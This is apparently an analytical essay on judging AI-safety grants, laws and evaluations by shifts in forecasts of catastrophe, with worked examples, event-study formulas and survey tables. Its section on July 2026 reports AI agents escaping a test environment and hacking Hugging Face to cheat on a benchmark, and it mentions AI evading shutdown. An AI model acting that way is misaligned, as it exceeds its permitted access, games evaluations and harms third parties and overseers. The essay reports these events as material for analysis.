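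The rule also covers changes of mind that come from thinking rather than from new observations of the world. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an idealised reasoner that learns logical facts by following a process of deduction and by thinking for longer. One of its theorems, "No Expected Net Update", shows that this reasoner learns to match its current beliefs to the beliefs it expects to hold later. Likewise, a coherent panel shouldn't expect hearing more arguments to make it calmer on average.

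The rule applies only to changes that the forecaster regards as learning. Skyrms states this assumption in *The Value of Knowledge* and shows how it can fail with the example of a prisoner who expects a brain parasite to make him draw the opposite lesson from whatever he observes. Carlsmith gives the more ordinary example of a nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane is in the air, but has no reason to raise the estimate now. Similarly, a forecaster may expect a polished presentation to reassure her for no good reason. She shouldn't lower her forecast beforehand, so the presentation can cause a predictable but worthless drop in her forecast.

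### A hard world and an easy one

Suppose the world is either hard, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or easy, with a 2% risk. The panel thinks the two are equally likely, so its forecast is 11%. Then an unexpected safety evaluation reveals which it is. If the world is hard, developers take precautions that cut the risk to 12%. If it is easy, they carry on as before.

In the hard world, the forecast rises from 11% to 12% because the bad news adds 9 points and the developers' response removes 8. A mechanical score would count the evaluation as adding a point of risk, even though it reduced risk by 8 points. In the easy world, the evaluation removes no risk, but the forecast falls by 9 points and the score credits the evaluation with all of them.

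Neither shift is close to the effect in its own world, but the two shifts average (1 − 9)/2 = −4 points. The true average effect is also −4, half of the 8 points removed in the hard world. The rule holds here because the news was +9 in one case and −9 in the other, so it cancelled.

Now suppose the forecasters knew all along that the evaluation was coming and how developers would respond. They think the risk is equally likely to be 12% or 2%, so they start at the average, 7%.

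| Case | Forecast before | Forecast after | Shift | True change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen, hard world | 11% | 12% | +1 | −8 |
| Unforeseen, easy world | 11% | 2% | −9 | 0 |
| Unforeseen, average | 11% | 7% | −4 | −4 |
| Foreseen, hard world | 7% | 12% | +5 | −8 |
| Foreseen, easy world | 7% | 2% | −5 | 0 |
| Foreseen, average | 7% | 7% | 0 | −4 |

The evaluation does as much good as before, but the average shift is now zero because the panel had already subtracted the 4 points from its forecast before the measurement began.

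An extra forecast made between the news and the response can separate their effects only if the response, like the news, surprises the panel. A panel that counts on the response will go straight from 11% to 12%. A panel that gives it even odds will go to 16%, then drop to 12% when developers act, so the drop shows only 4 of the 8 points by which the response lowers the risk.

So shifts in a forecast measure the effects of safety work when the work was unforeseen and the funder averages many cases, including both reassuring and alarming results. If evaluators published only when they found a danger, the average shift in this example would be +1.

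The unforeseen shifts lie 5 points either side of their average, so a funder would need 25 evaluations to know that average to within about one point (one standard error). Each evaluation would have to settle a different question about AI, since people can learn only once whether the world is hard or easy. For work that lowers the risk by 0.1 points on average, with equally large unforeseen shifts, the standard error would shrink to the size of the effect only after 2,500 evaluations.

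A coherent forecaster can't expect many large surprises. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a forum post, explains that the variances of all the forecaster's changes must add up to the variance of the final outcome. For an 11% forecast, that total is 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.098. A 5-point surprise accounts for 0.0025 of it, so the forecaster can expect at most about 39 such surprises before the question is settled. Averaging out the surprises is therefore realistic only for projects that reveal little compared with how much risk they remove.

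### Forecasters who break the rule

Real forecasters are not perfectly coherent, and *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a way to test how far they fall short. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability, so it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is reacting to something other than information.

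They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, these people changed their forecasts about 20% more than their gains in certainty justified, and those who changed them too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices for sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by close to the justified amount once they had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. For AI catastrophe, funders have panels rather than a market like Betfair.

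Random error in stated probabilities is enough to produce this pattern. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that such error makes even a rational forecaster appear to overreact. A forecast that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. Funders may well launch a programme just after forecasts have jumped and then wrongly credit it with the return to normal. The difference between two forecasts also has a larger error than either forecast. If each has a random error of 0.5 points, their difference has an error of about 0.7 points, seven times the effect of a grant that cuts risk by 0.1 points.

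Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants how likely catastrophe would be if evaluators found AI able to copy itself and evade shutdown. They asked this twice, once in a ten-minute exercise and once in an hour-long one. The sceptics' median was 0.25% in the short exercise and 1% in the long one. The wording differed slightly, and an hour's thought may produce a better forecast, but the fourfold difference did not reflect a change in the risk.

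Some errors are systematic and won't average out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes one such error, in which people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. If forecasters do this, a run of minor announcements could score higher than a real breakthrough. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, argues that people's beliefs often drift in predictable directions as they sort themselves into ideological camps. AI models can have a similar fault. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test for whether a model's changes of belief are predictable from its initial view, as happens when it interprets new evidence in favour of that view. It would be sensible to run that test on a panel of models before basing anyone's pay on the panel's forecasts.

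Ordinary news moves a forecast in the meantime. If a forecast starts at 6% and moves only in one-point steps, up or down with equal chance, it will take on average 6 × 94 = 564 steps to reach 0 or 100%. Spread evenly between now and 2050, that would be a one-point move roughly every two weeks. Commenters on the forum post objected that evidence arrives in bursts, and one described a model with hardly any visible movement. In that model, a forecaster starts at 50%, the danger is spread evenly over ten years, and no warning signs appear. Her forecast changes by only about 0.1 points in a typical week, which still matches the whole effect of the 0.1-point grant.

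Changes in the panel's membership cause a different kind of error, which has a known remedy. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI system that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings scored by human reviewers. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined partway through, the raw scores levelled off as though the system had stopped improving. After adjusting for who did the scoring, Zhang and Esposito found that the system had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

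They could make this adjustment because one reviewer had scored every batch. A catastrophe panel can do the same if old and new members forecast together for at least one round before any old members leave. But the adjustment assumes that each reviewer's strictness stays constant, which is harder to assume of forecasters because they are supposed to change their minds.

Arguments seem to change skilled forecasters' minds less than one might expect. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid participants for persuading others, but *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The audience at Soares's Harvard talk changed their views much more in an hour. A funder worried about persuasion should probably prefer a panel like the tournament's, though forecasters who are hard to persuade may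 also be slow to credit good work.

### Finding dangers, removing them and raising the alarm

This measure works worst for research that finds a danger. A useful warning shows people that the world is more dangerous than they thought, so it raises the forecast unless the response removes at least as much risk as the news added. In the hard world, developers would have had to cut the risk below 11% for the score to show any benefit. An evaluator who correctly reports that the world is easy looks like the most effective person in the field, which gives everyone a reason to withhold bad findings.

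Research that removes a danger at least tends to lower the forecast. The concerned group in the 2023 project put the risk at 2% if, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution to it, and at 23.8% otherwise. But the solution itself accounts for only part of this gap. Solving the problem by 2030 would also show that it was easier than many people feared, which should lower the forecast too.

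Failure to find a solution raises the forecast. The median concerned participant gave the solution a 5% chance. With these figures, the forecast starts at about 22.7% and rises by about a point if there is no solution by 2030. Researchers who tried and failed did no harm, and may have ruled out some bad ideas, but they would lose credit under a before-and-after score. As with evaluations, a funder would need to average over both failures and successes to get a fair figure.

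Advocacy's effect on forecasts is the hardest to interpret because one campaign can present arguments, draw attention to evidence and bring about a law. The concerned group put the risk at 25% if public concern about AI rose and 20.5% if it didn't. They put it at 18% if the regulation they considered passed and 27.8% if it didn't. A campaign that raises concern this year and wins a law in three years could easily score unfavourably at first and favourably later, even if it was worthwhile from the start.

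These figures also don't directly show the effect of a law. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that most participants considered what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. A law may make people safer and also be a sign that AI has become alarming enough for legislators to act, so a forecaster who gives a higher risk if the law passes may still think it a good law. The forecast may also already include part of the law's effect. In the 2026 wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, the median expert gave even odds that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. Campaigners who won such a restriction would bring about something the panel already thought as likely as not.

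Real disasters can also raise alarm and bring protection. The 2023 project included questions about a series of incidents in which AI kills growing numbers of people. The concerned group put the risk of existential catastrophe after such incidents at 37% in a ten-minute exercise and at 17% in an hour-long exercise on a similar question. Both times, it put the risk at about 23% if the incidents didn't happen. The group had only eleven people, so this is weak evidence, but the incidents raised the forecast in the first exercise and lowered it in the second.

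### The value of finding out

Evaluators can reasonably reply that information is valuable because people make better decisions with it, so a rise in the forecast doesn't count against the work that caused it. Skyrms sets out the standard proof, due to I. J. Good, that someone who looks at free information before choosing does at least as well, on average, as someone who chooses without it, and does strictly better if there is any chance that the information will change the choice. This is because a person who has the information can still make the choice they would have made without it.

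This is correct, and it's the reason to fund evaluations. But it justifies paying for better decisions, which a forecast shift doesn't measure. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that looking before you act is rational only when it makes your action depend on what you find. Suppose developers ignored the evaluation in the example. The forecast would still move 9 points, to 20% or 2%, but nobody would be any safer. Zhang and Esposito similarly prove that if a company has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluating its AI system is worth nothing, however accurate the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns that other priorities may override accurate results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

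The phrase "value of information" can mislead here. Rosenberg and colleagues use it for how much, on average, learning the answer to a question would change a participant's belief. That is a sensible way to find out what people disagree about, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone would act differently. By this measure, whether major powers would go to war was one of the most valuable questions for the concerned group.

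An evaluation can be valuable even if it doesn't lower the risk. In the example of the hard and easy worlds, suppose developers consider the expense of the precautions as bad as 3 points of risk. The precautions remove 8 points in the hard world and none in the easy one, an average of 4, so developers who don't know which world they are in will take them, and the average risk will be 7%. With an evaluation, developers take the precautions only in the hard world. The average risk is still 7%, but they avoid a pointless expense half the time, so the evaluation is worth 1.5 points on average. The forecast moves up or down by 5 points, depending on the result. If the precautions were free, the forecast would move just as far, but the evaluation would be worthless because developers would take the precautions whatever the result.

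To value an evaluation, a funder therefore has to ask what developers would do after each possible result, what they would do without one, and how much better off everyone would be. The funder can set the credit before the result is known and pay the same amount for good news as for bad. In the original example, the precautions were free but developers would not have taken them unprompted, so the credit would be 4 points.

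## Measuring the shift after an event

Economists have a similar problem when they measure how a law or an election affected the value of companies. Share prices move every day for many reasons, and nobody can see how they would have moved if the vote had gone the other way. Economists often use event studies, which infer an event's effect from the change in a price around the time the news came out. A funder could do the same with a catastrophe forecast, but would run into the same difficulties.

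### The formula and the 2004 election

The researcher first chooses a window, which opens before the news and closes after it, and reads the price at both ends. If people saw the event coming, the opening price already included part of its effect, so the change between the two readings is too small. The last step is therefore to divide the change by how surprising the event was. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, write this as

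$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{1 - \pi}$$

where π is the probability that people gave the event when the window opened. This is the same equation that links the forecast shift to the with-and-without difference, solved for the difference.

Their main example is the 2004 US presidential election between George W. Bush and John Kerry. On election day, leaked exit polls suggested that Kerry was ahead. Between 3 and 5 p.m., Bush's chances on a prediction market fell by about 30 points, and futures on the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by about 0.7%. Dividing 0.7% by 0.3 gives an estimate that a Bush victory would raise share prices by about 2.3% compared with a Kerry victory. As the actual results came in between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., Bush's chances rose by 65 points and the futures rose by 1.3%, which gives an estimate of 2.0%. Snowberg and colleagues repeated the calculation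 for every half hour and got an average effect of 2.1%, with a standard error of 0.5%.

A researcher without the prediction market would have had to pick one window and guess Bush's chances at its start. The table shows the results of guessing 50% for nine reasonable windows.

| Window opens | Closes 1 a.m., when networks called Ohio | Closes 9:30 a.m. next day | Closes 4 p.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
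| Election day, 9:30 a.m. | 0.8% | 1.2% | −1.5% |
| Just before the exit polls leaked | 1.4% | 1.8% | −0.9% |
| 8 p.m., when many eastern polls closed | 2.1% | 2.6% | −0.2% |

The estimates range from −1.5% to 2.6%, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. The three with the wrong sign all come from windows that ended when the stock market closed the next afternoon. The guess about Bush's chances matters even more. A Kerry supporter might have said 30%, and someone who trusted a well-known economic model of elections might have said 90%. With those priors included, only one of the 27 estimates is 2.1%, and they range from −7.5% to 12.8%.

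Each guess about how likely an event was also needs to be accurate, not just the average. Santa-Clara and Valkanov studied presidential elections from 1928 to 1996 and found no difference between the parties' effects on share prices. Their method in effect gave each party an even chance in every election, and it gives an effect of 1.3% for a Republican victory, with a standard error of 0.9%. Snowberg and colleagues used odds from the betting markets of the time instead, and the estimate rose to 3.0%, with a standard error of 1.2%. Random errors in the measure of surprise pull the estimate towards zero. For the same reason, a funder who assumed that every bill or grant had an even chance would tend to underrate them all.

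### What a second market fixes

Pairing the share price with a market on the event itself solves several of these problems. The second market measures the surprise, so nobody has to guess it. It also lets the researcher cut one window into many short ones and estimate

$$\Delta\,\text{price} = \alpha + \beta \times \Delta\,\text{probability of the event} + \text{error.}$$

The slope β is the effect. News unrelated to the event moves the price but not the event's probability, so it adds to the error without biasing the slope.

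Donald Rumsfeld resigned as defence secretary the day after the 2006 congressional elections, and share prices rose. In an ordinary event study, the estimated effect of the Republicans' loss of the House of Representatives would have been a fall in share prices of more than 2%, or a rise of more than 2% if the window included the resignation. Using the paired markets, Snowberg and colleagues found that losing the House had no measurable effect and losing the Senate lowered prices by 0.2%.

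A second market doesn't show what caused what. Over the whole 2004 campaign, the same regression implies that a Bush victory would raise share prices by as much as 24%. The estimate is that large because a strong economy both raises share prices and helps a sitting president. A foreign threat can also affect both markets. If it makes war more likely, shares in arms makers rise, and so do the chances of the candidate who seems better at running a war. Election night avoids these problems because everyone has already voted, so changes in share prices can't affect the count.

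Studying AI laws over several months has the same problem. Legislators are more likely to pass a safety law when AI looks dangerous, so the law's chances and the forecast of catastrophe would rise together, and the law would seem to do harm. The nearest equivalent of election night is probably the last few hours before a close vote or a court ruling on a fixed date. Even then, the result would also reveal how worried legislators are. The method also needs a catastrophe forecast that responds within hours. AIRO forecasts only once a week, so a funder who uses it would again have to measure the shift over a single long window, although with a better figure for how surprising the result was.

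Another way to remove unrelated news is to compare two prices that it should affect equally. Snowberg and colleagues describe Seema Jayachandran's study of the week when Senator Jeffords left the Republican Party, giving the Democrats control of the Senate. Companies associated with the Democrats gained value relative to those associated with the Republicans, but the comparison could not show whether shares as a whole rose or fell. A funder could likewise compare forecasts of cyber and biological disasters after a law against AI-enabled hacking. This would work if the law affected only hacking, but a law that reduced both risks equally would get no credit.

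### A safety law

Suppose a safety law passes and a panel's forecast of catastrophe falls from 6.0% to 5.7%. If the panel gave the bill a 70% chance beforehand, the implied effect is

$$\frac{5.7 - 6.0}{1 - 0.7} = -1 \text{ percentage point.}$$

If the panel gave the law a 90% chance of passing, the implied effect is −0.3/0.1 = −3 points. The same risk forecasts therefore support two answers that differ by a factor of three, and the answer becomes more sensitive to the estimated chance of passage as that chance rises. For the effect to be −3 points, the panel must have thought the risk would be 8.7% without the law. A funder could at least ask the panel whether it believed that.

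Real laws may well fall in this awkward range. In 2026, 59 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that the US would pass legislation requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. If such a law lowered the forecast of catastrophe by 0.3 points, the implied effect would be −2 points. But small crowds can easily be off by 5 points, and the implied effect would be −1.5 points if the forecasters had said 80%, or −3 if they had said 90%.

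The forecast also moves when nothing in particular has happened. If the standard deviation of that movement over a window is 0.2 points, a fall of 0.3 points is only 1.5 standard deviations, which could be chance by the usual threshold of about two. Dividing by the surprise doesn't help, because it enlarges the random movement by the same factor as the shift. The two answers become −1 point with a standard error of 0.67 and −3 points with a standard error of 2.

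### How many events it would take

One way round the noise is to average over many similar events. The number needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^{2}.$$

Here *σ* is the typical wander over a window, and *δ* is the shift that each event really causes. The two *z* terms come from the normal distribution and set how sure the funder wants to be. The first is 1.96 if the funder accepts a 5% chance of seeing an effect where there is none (*α*). The second is 0.84 if the funder wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there (*β*, the chance of missing it, is then 20%). For a grant that lowers the risk by 0.01 points, or one basis point,

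$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.2}{0.01}\right)^{2} = 56^{2} \approx 3{,}100.$$

At the earlier figure of $100 million per basis point, 3,100 such grants would cost about $310 billion. Each grant would also need its own week, because the effects of two grants announced in the same week can't be separated. At one grant a week, the study would take sixty years and end long after the forecast's 2050 deadline.

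The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that every grant is a complete surprise. If the panel had given each grant a 50% chance beforehand, the shifts would be half as large, and the funder would need four times as many announcements, about 12,500.

Shorter windows help if the forecast drifts because of news. The variance of a randomly drifting forecast grows in proportion to time, so the funder would need only a seventh as many grants, about 450, with windows of a day instead of a week. But some of the variation comes from random error in the forecasters' answers, which is as large after a day as after a year. If that error alone makes two readings differ by about 0.7 points, the funder would need nearly 40,000 grants, however short the window.

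Large events are easier to measure. Four laws like the one in the example, each moving the forecast by 0.3 points, would be enough to detect an average effect at the same standard. An event study of catastrophe forecasts might therefore help measure the effects of major laws and treaties, if there were enough of them and they were at all alike, but it can't score individual grants.

### How forecasters react to news

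The formula also assumes that forecasters have fully and correctly taken in the news by the time the window closes. The largest body of evidence on whether they do comes from a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament that ended in 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 of the tournament's forecasts on almost 500 questions.

Most people changed their forecasts rarely but by a lot. The average member of the main sample made one forecast per question and revised it once, and the average revision was 20 percentage points. The typical question stayed open for nearly three months. If a catastrophe panel behaved like this, most members would not yet have reacted a week after a law passed. Superforecasters working in teams averaged five forecasts per question, and their average revision was 11 points. A panel of superforecasters could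 use a shorter measurement window, but it would still need several weeks.

The most accurate people made small, frequent changes to their forecasts. Their average error score was 0.29, compared with 0.43 for people who made large, infrequent changes, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). But Atanasov and colleagues don't recommend simply telling people to change their forecasts less. Those who made small changes had started with better forecasts, so they had less to correct.

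To find out whether people moved too little or too much, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecast on each question as if all the changes had been up to 30% larger or smaller. About 65% of people would have scored better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones. This suggests that people underreacted, but only slightly, since enlarging everyone's changes by 20–30% improved the average score by just 0.3%. But on Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares the movement in a forecast with the uncertainty it resolves, the same people moved too much. Only those who made small changes came close to the right amount of movement.

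The two results are compatible, because a forecaster can respond too weakly to important news and also change her forecast for no good reason. The first test scored only final forecasts, while the second counted every change. For an event study, the needless changes look worse than the underreaction. The median forecaster would have done best with changes 10% larger, so correcting for underreaction would turn a shift of 0.3 points into about 0.33. Needless changes add to the wander, and the number of events required grows with the square of the wander.

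A bigger obstacle may be that people change their forecasts in large steps. When the tournament's forecasters entered a new forecast, they most often repeated the old one. The next most common changes were 10 and 5 percentage points. Someone who thinks in steps of 5 points will not change their forecast for a law that should move it by 0.3 points, let alone a grant that should move it by 0.01. Organisers can ask for answers in basis points, but people's opinions may not be that precise.

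AI models can at least give finer answers and read the news every week. *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested how models respond to news, using 1,613 pairs, each a Metaculus question and an article published later. Each model forecast once without the article and once with it, and the paper compared the change with the human crowd's change over the same period. The best model agreed with the crowd about the direction (up, down or no change) only 35% of the time, and the models' changes were often too cautious or inconsistent.

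When Yuan and colleagues asked models directly whether an article should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. The two larger models did worse when given every article since the question opened instead of only the latest. They began to report shifts when the crowd's forecast had not changed. That would be a serious fault in a panel that searches the web every week, because every batch of articles could nudge the forecast.

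These results are limited evidence about AIRO, however. The largest model in the test had 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025, and the models on AIRO's panel are far more capable. The models in the test also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, while even the smallest movement in the crowd's forecast counted as a change, so a model could be marked wrong for not reporting a shift too small for its scale. And the crowd isn't always right. The test would be worth repeating with AIRO's models and with questions whose probabilities are below 10%.

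### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The event was about as prominent as any in AI safety so far, so if event studies work anywhere in this field, they should work here.

The first problem is deciding when the news came out. According to a chronology by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agent was its own, and Hugging Face published many more details on 27 July. Fortune's *Greg Brockman on the week two OpenAI AI models went rogue* (2026), on the OpenAI president's view of events, appeared on 28 July. Kahn (2026) was still drawing lessons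 for other companies from what OpenAI had reported when he published *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* on 1 September.

A window from 20 to 26 July would include OpenAI's admission and little of what followed, but few human forecasters revise their answers within a week. A two-month window would give them time but would also include many other events. By 4 August, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic had revealed hacking incidents of its own, New York's governor had halted data centre permits for a year, and the first major amendment to the EU's AI Act had come into force. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also reports an open letter of 28 July, in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies warned about automated AI research. July's model releases, listed in a newsletter by Willison, included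 GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Any of these could change a forecast of catastrophe. Without the break-in, the Anthropic incidents and the letter might not have had the same effect, or might not have happened at all.

How surprising the event was is just as hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that nobody should have been surprised that the models were capable of the attack, since several benchmarks and expert assessments had suggested they were. Whether people should have expected the models to carry it out is a separate question. Suppose a panel's forecast rose by 0.2 points after the attack. If the panel had given such an incident a 10% chance, the implied effect is 0.22 points, but if it had given it an 80% chance, the effect is 1 point. If the event is defined narrowly, as an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, it was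 almost a complete surprise. But in a world without that specific attack, another company's agents might have done much the same thing a few weeks later.

It isn't clear that any public forecast of catastrophe moved. Before the break-in, the crowd on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. That forecast had gone from 25% with 415 forecasters to 27% with 434 and back to 25% with 468, so a change of two points is ordinary. But a rise from 25% to 27% would mean that the risk from AI had grown by about 11% relative to all other risks, so an important event could be mistaken for noise. The forecast on the companion question, whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, had fallen to 30% before the break-in, from earlier readings of 57% and 45%.

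The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its expert panel, LEAP, answered between 19 May and 10 June, and AIRO's launch forecasts date from 10 September. The experts gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, while the forecast from AI models was 6%. The 4-point difference doesn't show that forecasts rose after a frightening summer, because it compares human experts with AI models.

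Forecasts of catastrophe from any cause offer a partial check, similar to Jayachandran's comparison of companies. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a 4.2% risk by 2050 for the experts and 8.5% for the models. Subtracting the AI risk leaves roughly 2.2% and 2.5% for everything else, though medians don't subtract exactly. Almost the whole gap between the panels therefore concerns AI. This could be because the summer's news made forecasters more worried about AI in particular, or because AI models have always rated the danger from AI higher than experts do. A single reading from each panel isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

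Measuring the effect of OpenAI's response would be even harder. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company said it would slow the development of its models and overhaul its research and training systems. Two days earlier, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI was dissolving its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and giving its duties to other groups. The slowdown and overhaul should lower a forecast of catastrophe, and dissolving the team should probably raise it. A weekly panel would most likely have accounted for both in the same forecast, and if their effects had cancelled out, the response would have looked worthless.

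A researcher could still learn something from July by using Yuan and colleagues' design. They would take an AI model whose training data ends before the break-in and ask it many times for the chance of catastrophe, with and without showing it OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. The open letter and the new models would be absent from both sets of answers, and repetition would average out the random error. The result would measure only the model's reaction to one document, and would leave out whatever OpenAI and others did afterwards because of the break-in.

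## Comparing forecasts with and without an intervention

Comparing forecasts with and without a measure doesn't require an event, a time window around it, or an estimate of how much it surprised people. The panel gives both forecasts on the same day, so no news arrives between them and the panel's membership doesn't change. It doesn't matter how likely the measure is to be adopted, because one forecast assumes it is and the other assumes it isn't. A funder can therefore compare several versions of a bill before anyone has introduced one.

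Some of the forecasters' errors also cancel. Suppose the right answers are 6% without a grant and 5.9% with it, and a forecaster's estimates are all 30% too high. She will say 7.8% and 7.67%, a difference of 0.13 points instead of 0.1. That error of 0.03 points is small compared with the 0.7 points of noise that can separate two forecasts made at different times, but this depends on her making the same mistake in both answers.

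The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that forecasters can judge the risk in a world that may be quite unlike theirs. Surveys give some evidence on how well people judge imaginary worlds. The second is that the world with the intervention differs from the world without it only in the intervention and its consequences. This assumption can fail even if the forecasters are perfect.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

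*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked them for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then asked again under thirteen assumptions about what AI models could do, and again with safeguards in place. The table gives some of the experts' medians.

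| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but both safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard would require AI companies to keep their leading models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). The other is a law that would make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. Together, the safeguards change the forecast by 0.4 − 1.25 = −0.85 percentage points, which removes about nine-tenths of the risk that the AI ability had added. Even if every epidemic killed only 100,000 people, that would mean 850 fewer expected deaths a year. But the 0.4% figure assumes conditions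 that don't exist yet. The US has no binding screening rule that covers all private suppliers, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

The same people badly misjudged when AI would reach the tested abilities. Most thought it would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched the virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another listed ability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

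This kind of mistake distorts the estimated value of safeguards even if the conditional forecasts are right. If the safeguards are worth 0.85 points in a world where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, a panel that gives that world a 10% chance will value them at about 0.085 points. If the true chance is 50%, they are worth five times as much.

Taken literally, the o3 result should also have raised the experts' forecast from 0.3% to about 1.5%, but it doesn't seem to have done so. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey that asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about 2028. Their median forecast was again 0.3%. The survey's definition was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two panels differed, so this isn't a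 clean test. Still, it suggests that people's predictions of what they would believe after an event can be a poor guide to what forecasters believe once it has happened.

The later survey also included forecasts of a with-and-without difference that could be checked, which is rare, because a randomised trial measured both outcomes. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use language models. Before the results came in, the forecasters predicted how many in each group would complete all three core tasks.

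| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The forecasters expected a large benefit, but the trial found none. If the trial's two groups were equal in size, about five people succeeded without language models and four with them. The true benefit could still be a few percentage points, but 15 would be hard to reconcile with that result. The virologists' estimate for the internet-only group was more than four times too high, yet their predicted difference between the groups was only slightly further off than the superforecasters'. This is some evidence that errors shared by both estimates cancel when one is subtracted from the other. It shouldn't reassure a funder much, since every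 set of forecasters got the difference wrong by at least 9 points.

The surveys erred in opposite directions. AI matched virologists on a written test years earlier than forecasters expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory much less than they expected.

### A workshop and a survey of 24 risks

In an earlier attempt, in 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop on AI policy. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered each question on average (Aldred 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*). One question was whether AI agents would improve themselves by rewriting the software around them. The median forecast was 90% if models could freely call themselves through their programming interfaces, and 67% if a policy restricted this. Aldred concluded that anyone worried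 about such agents should see the restriction as potentially high-impact.

The workshop's other forecasts suggest a more modest effect. Participants gave the interface restriction a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. They gave a 5% chance to its adoption together with export controls, which would ban Americans from openly releasing powerful models. So in five-sevenths of the worlds with the restriction, the export controls were there too, and in those worlds the chance of self-improvement was 60%. If *x* is the chance with the interface restriction alone,

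$$\tfrac{5}{7}\times 60\% + \tfrac{2}{7}\times x = 67\%, \qquad x \approx 85\%.$$

The restriction alone would therefore lower the chance from 90% to about 85%, and most of the 23-point drop would come from export controls. The 85% is rough because medians from so few people don't combine exactly. But anyone who assumes that a government has passed one AI law will tend to assume that it has passed others.

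The much larger survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the five-year chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards, while under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

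| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
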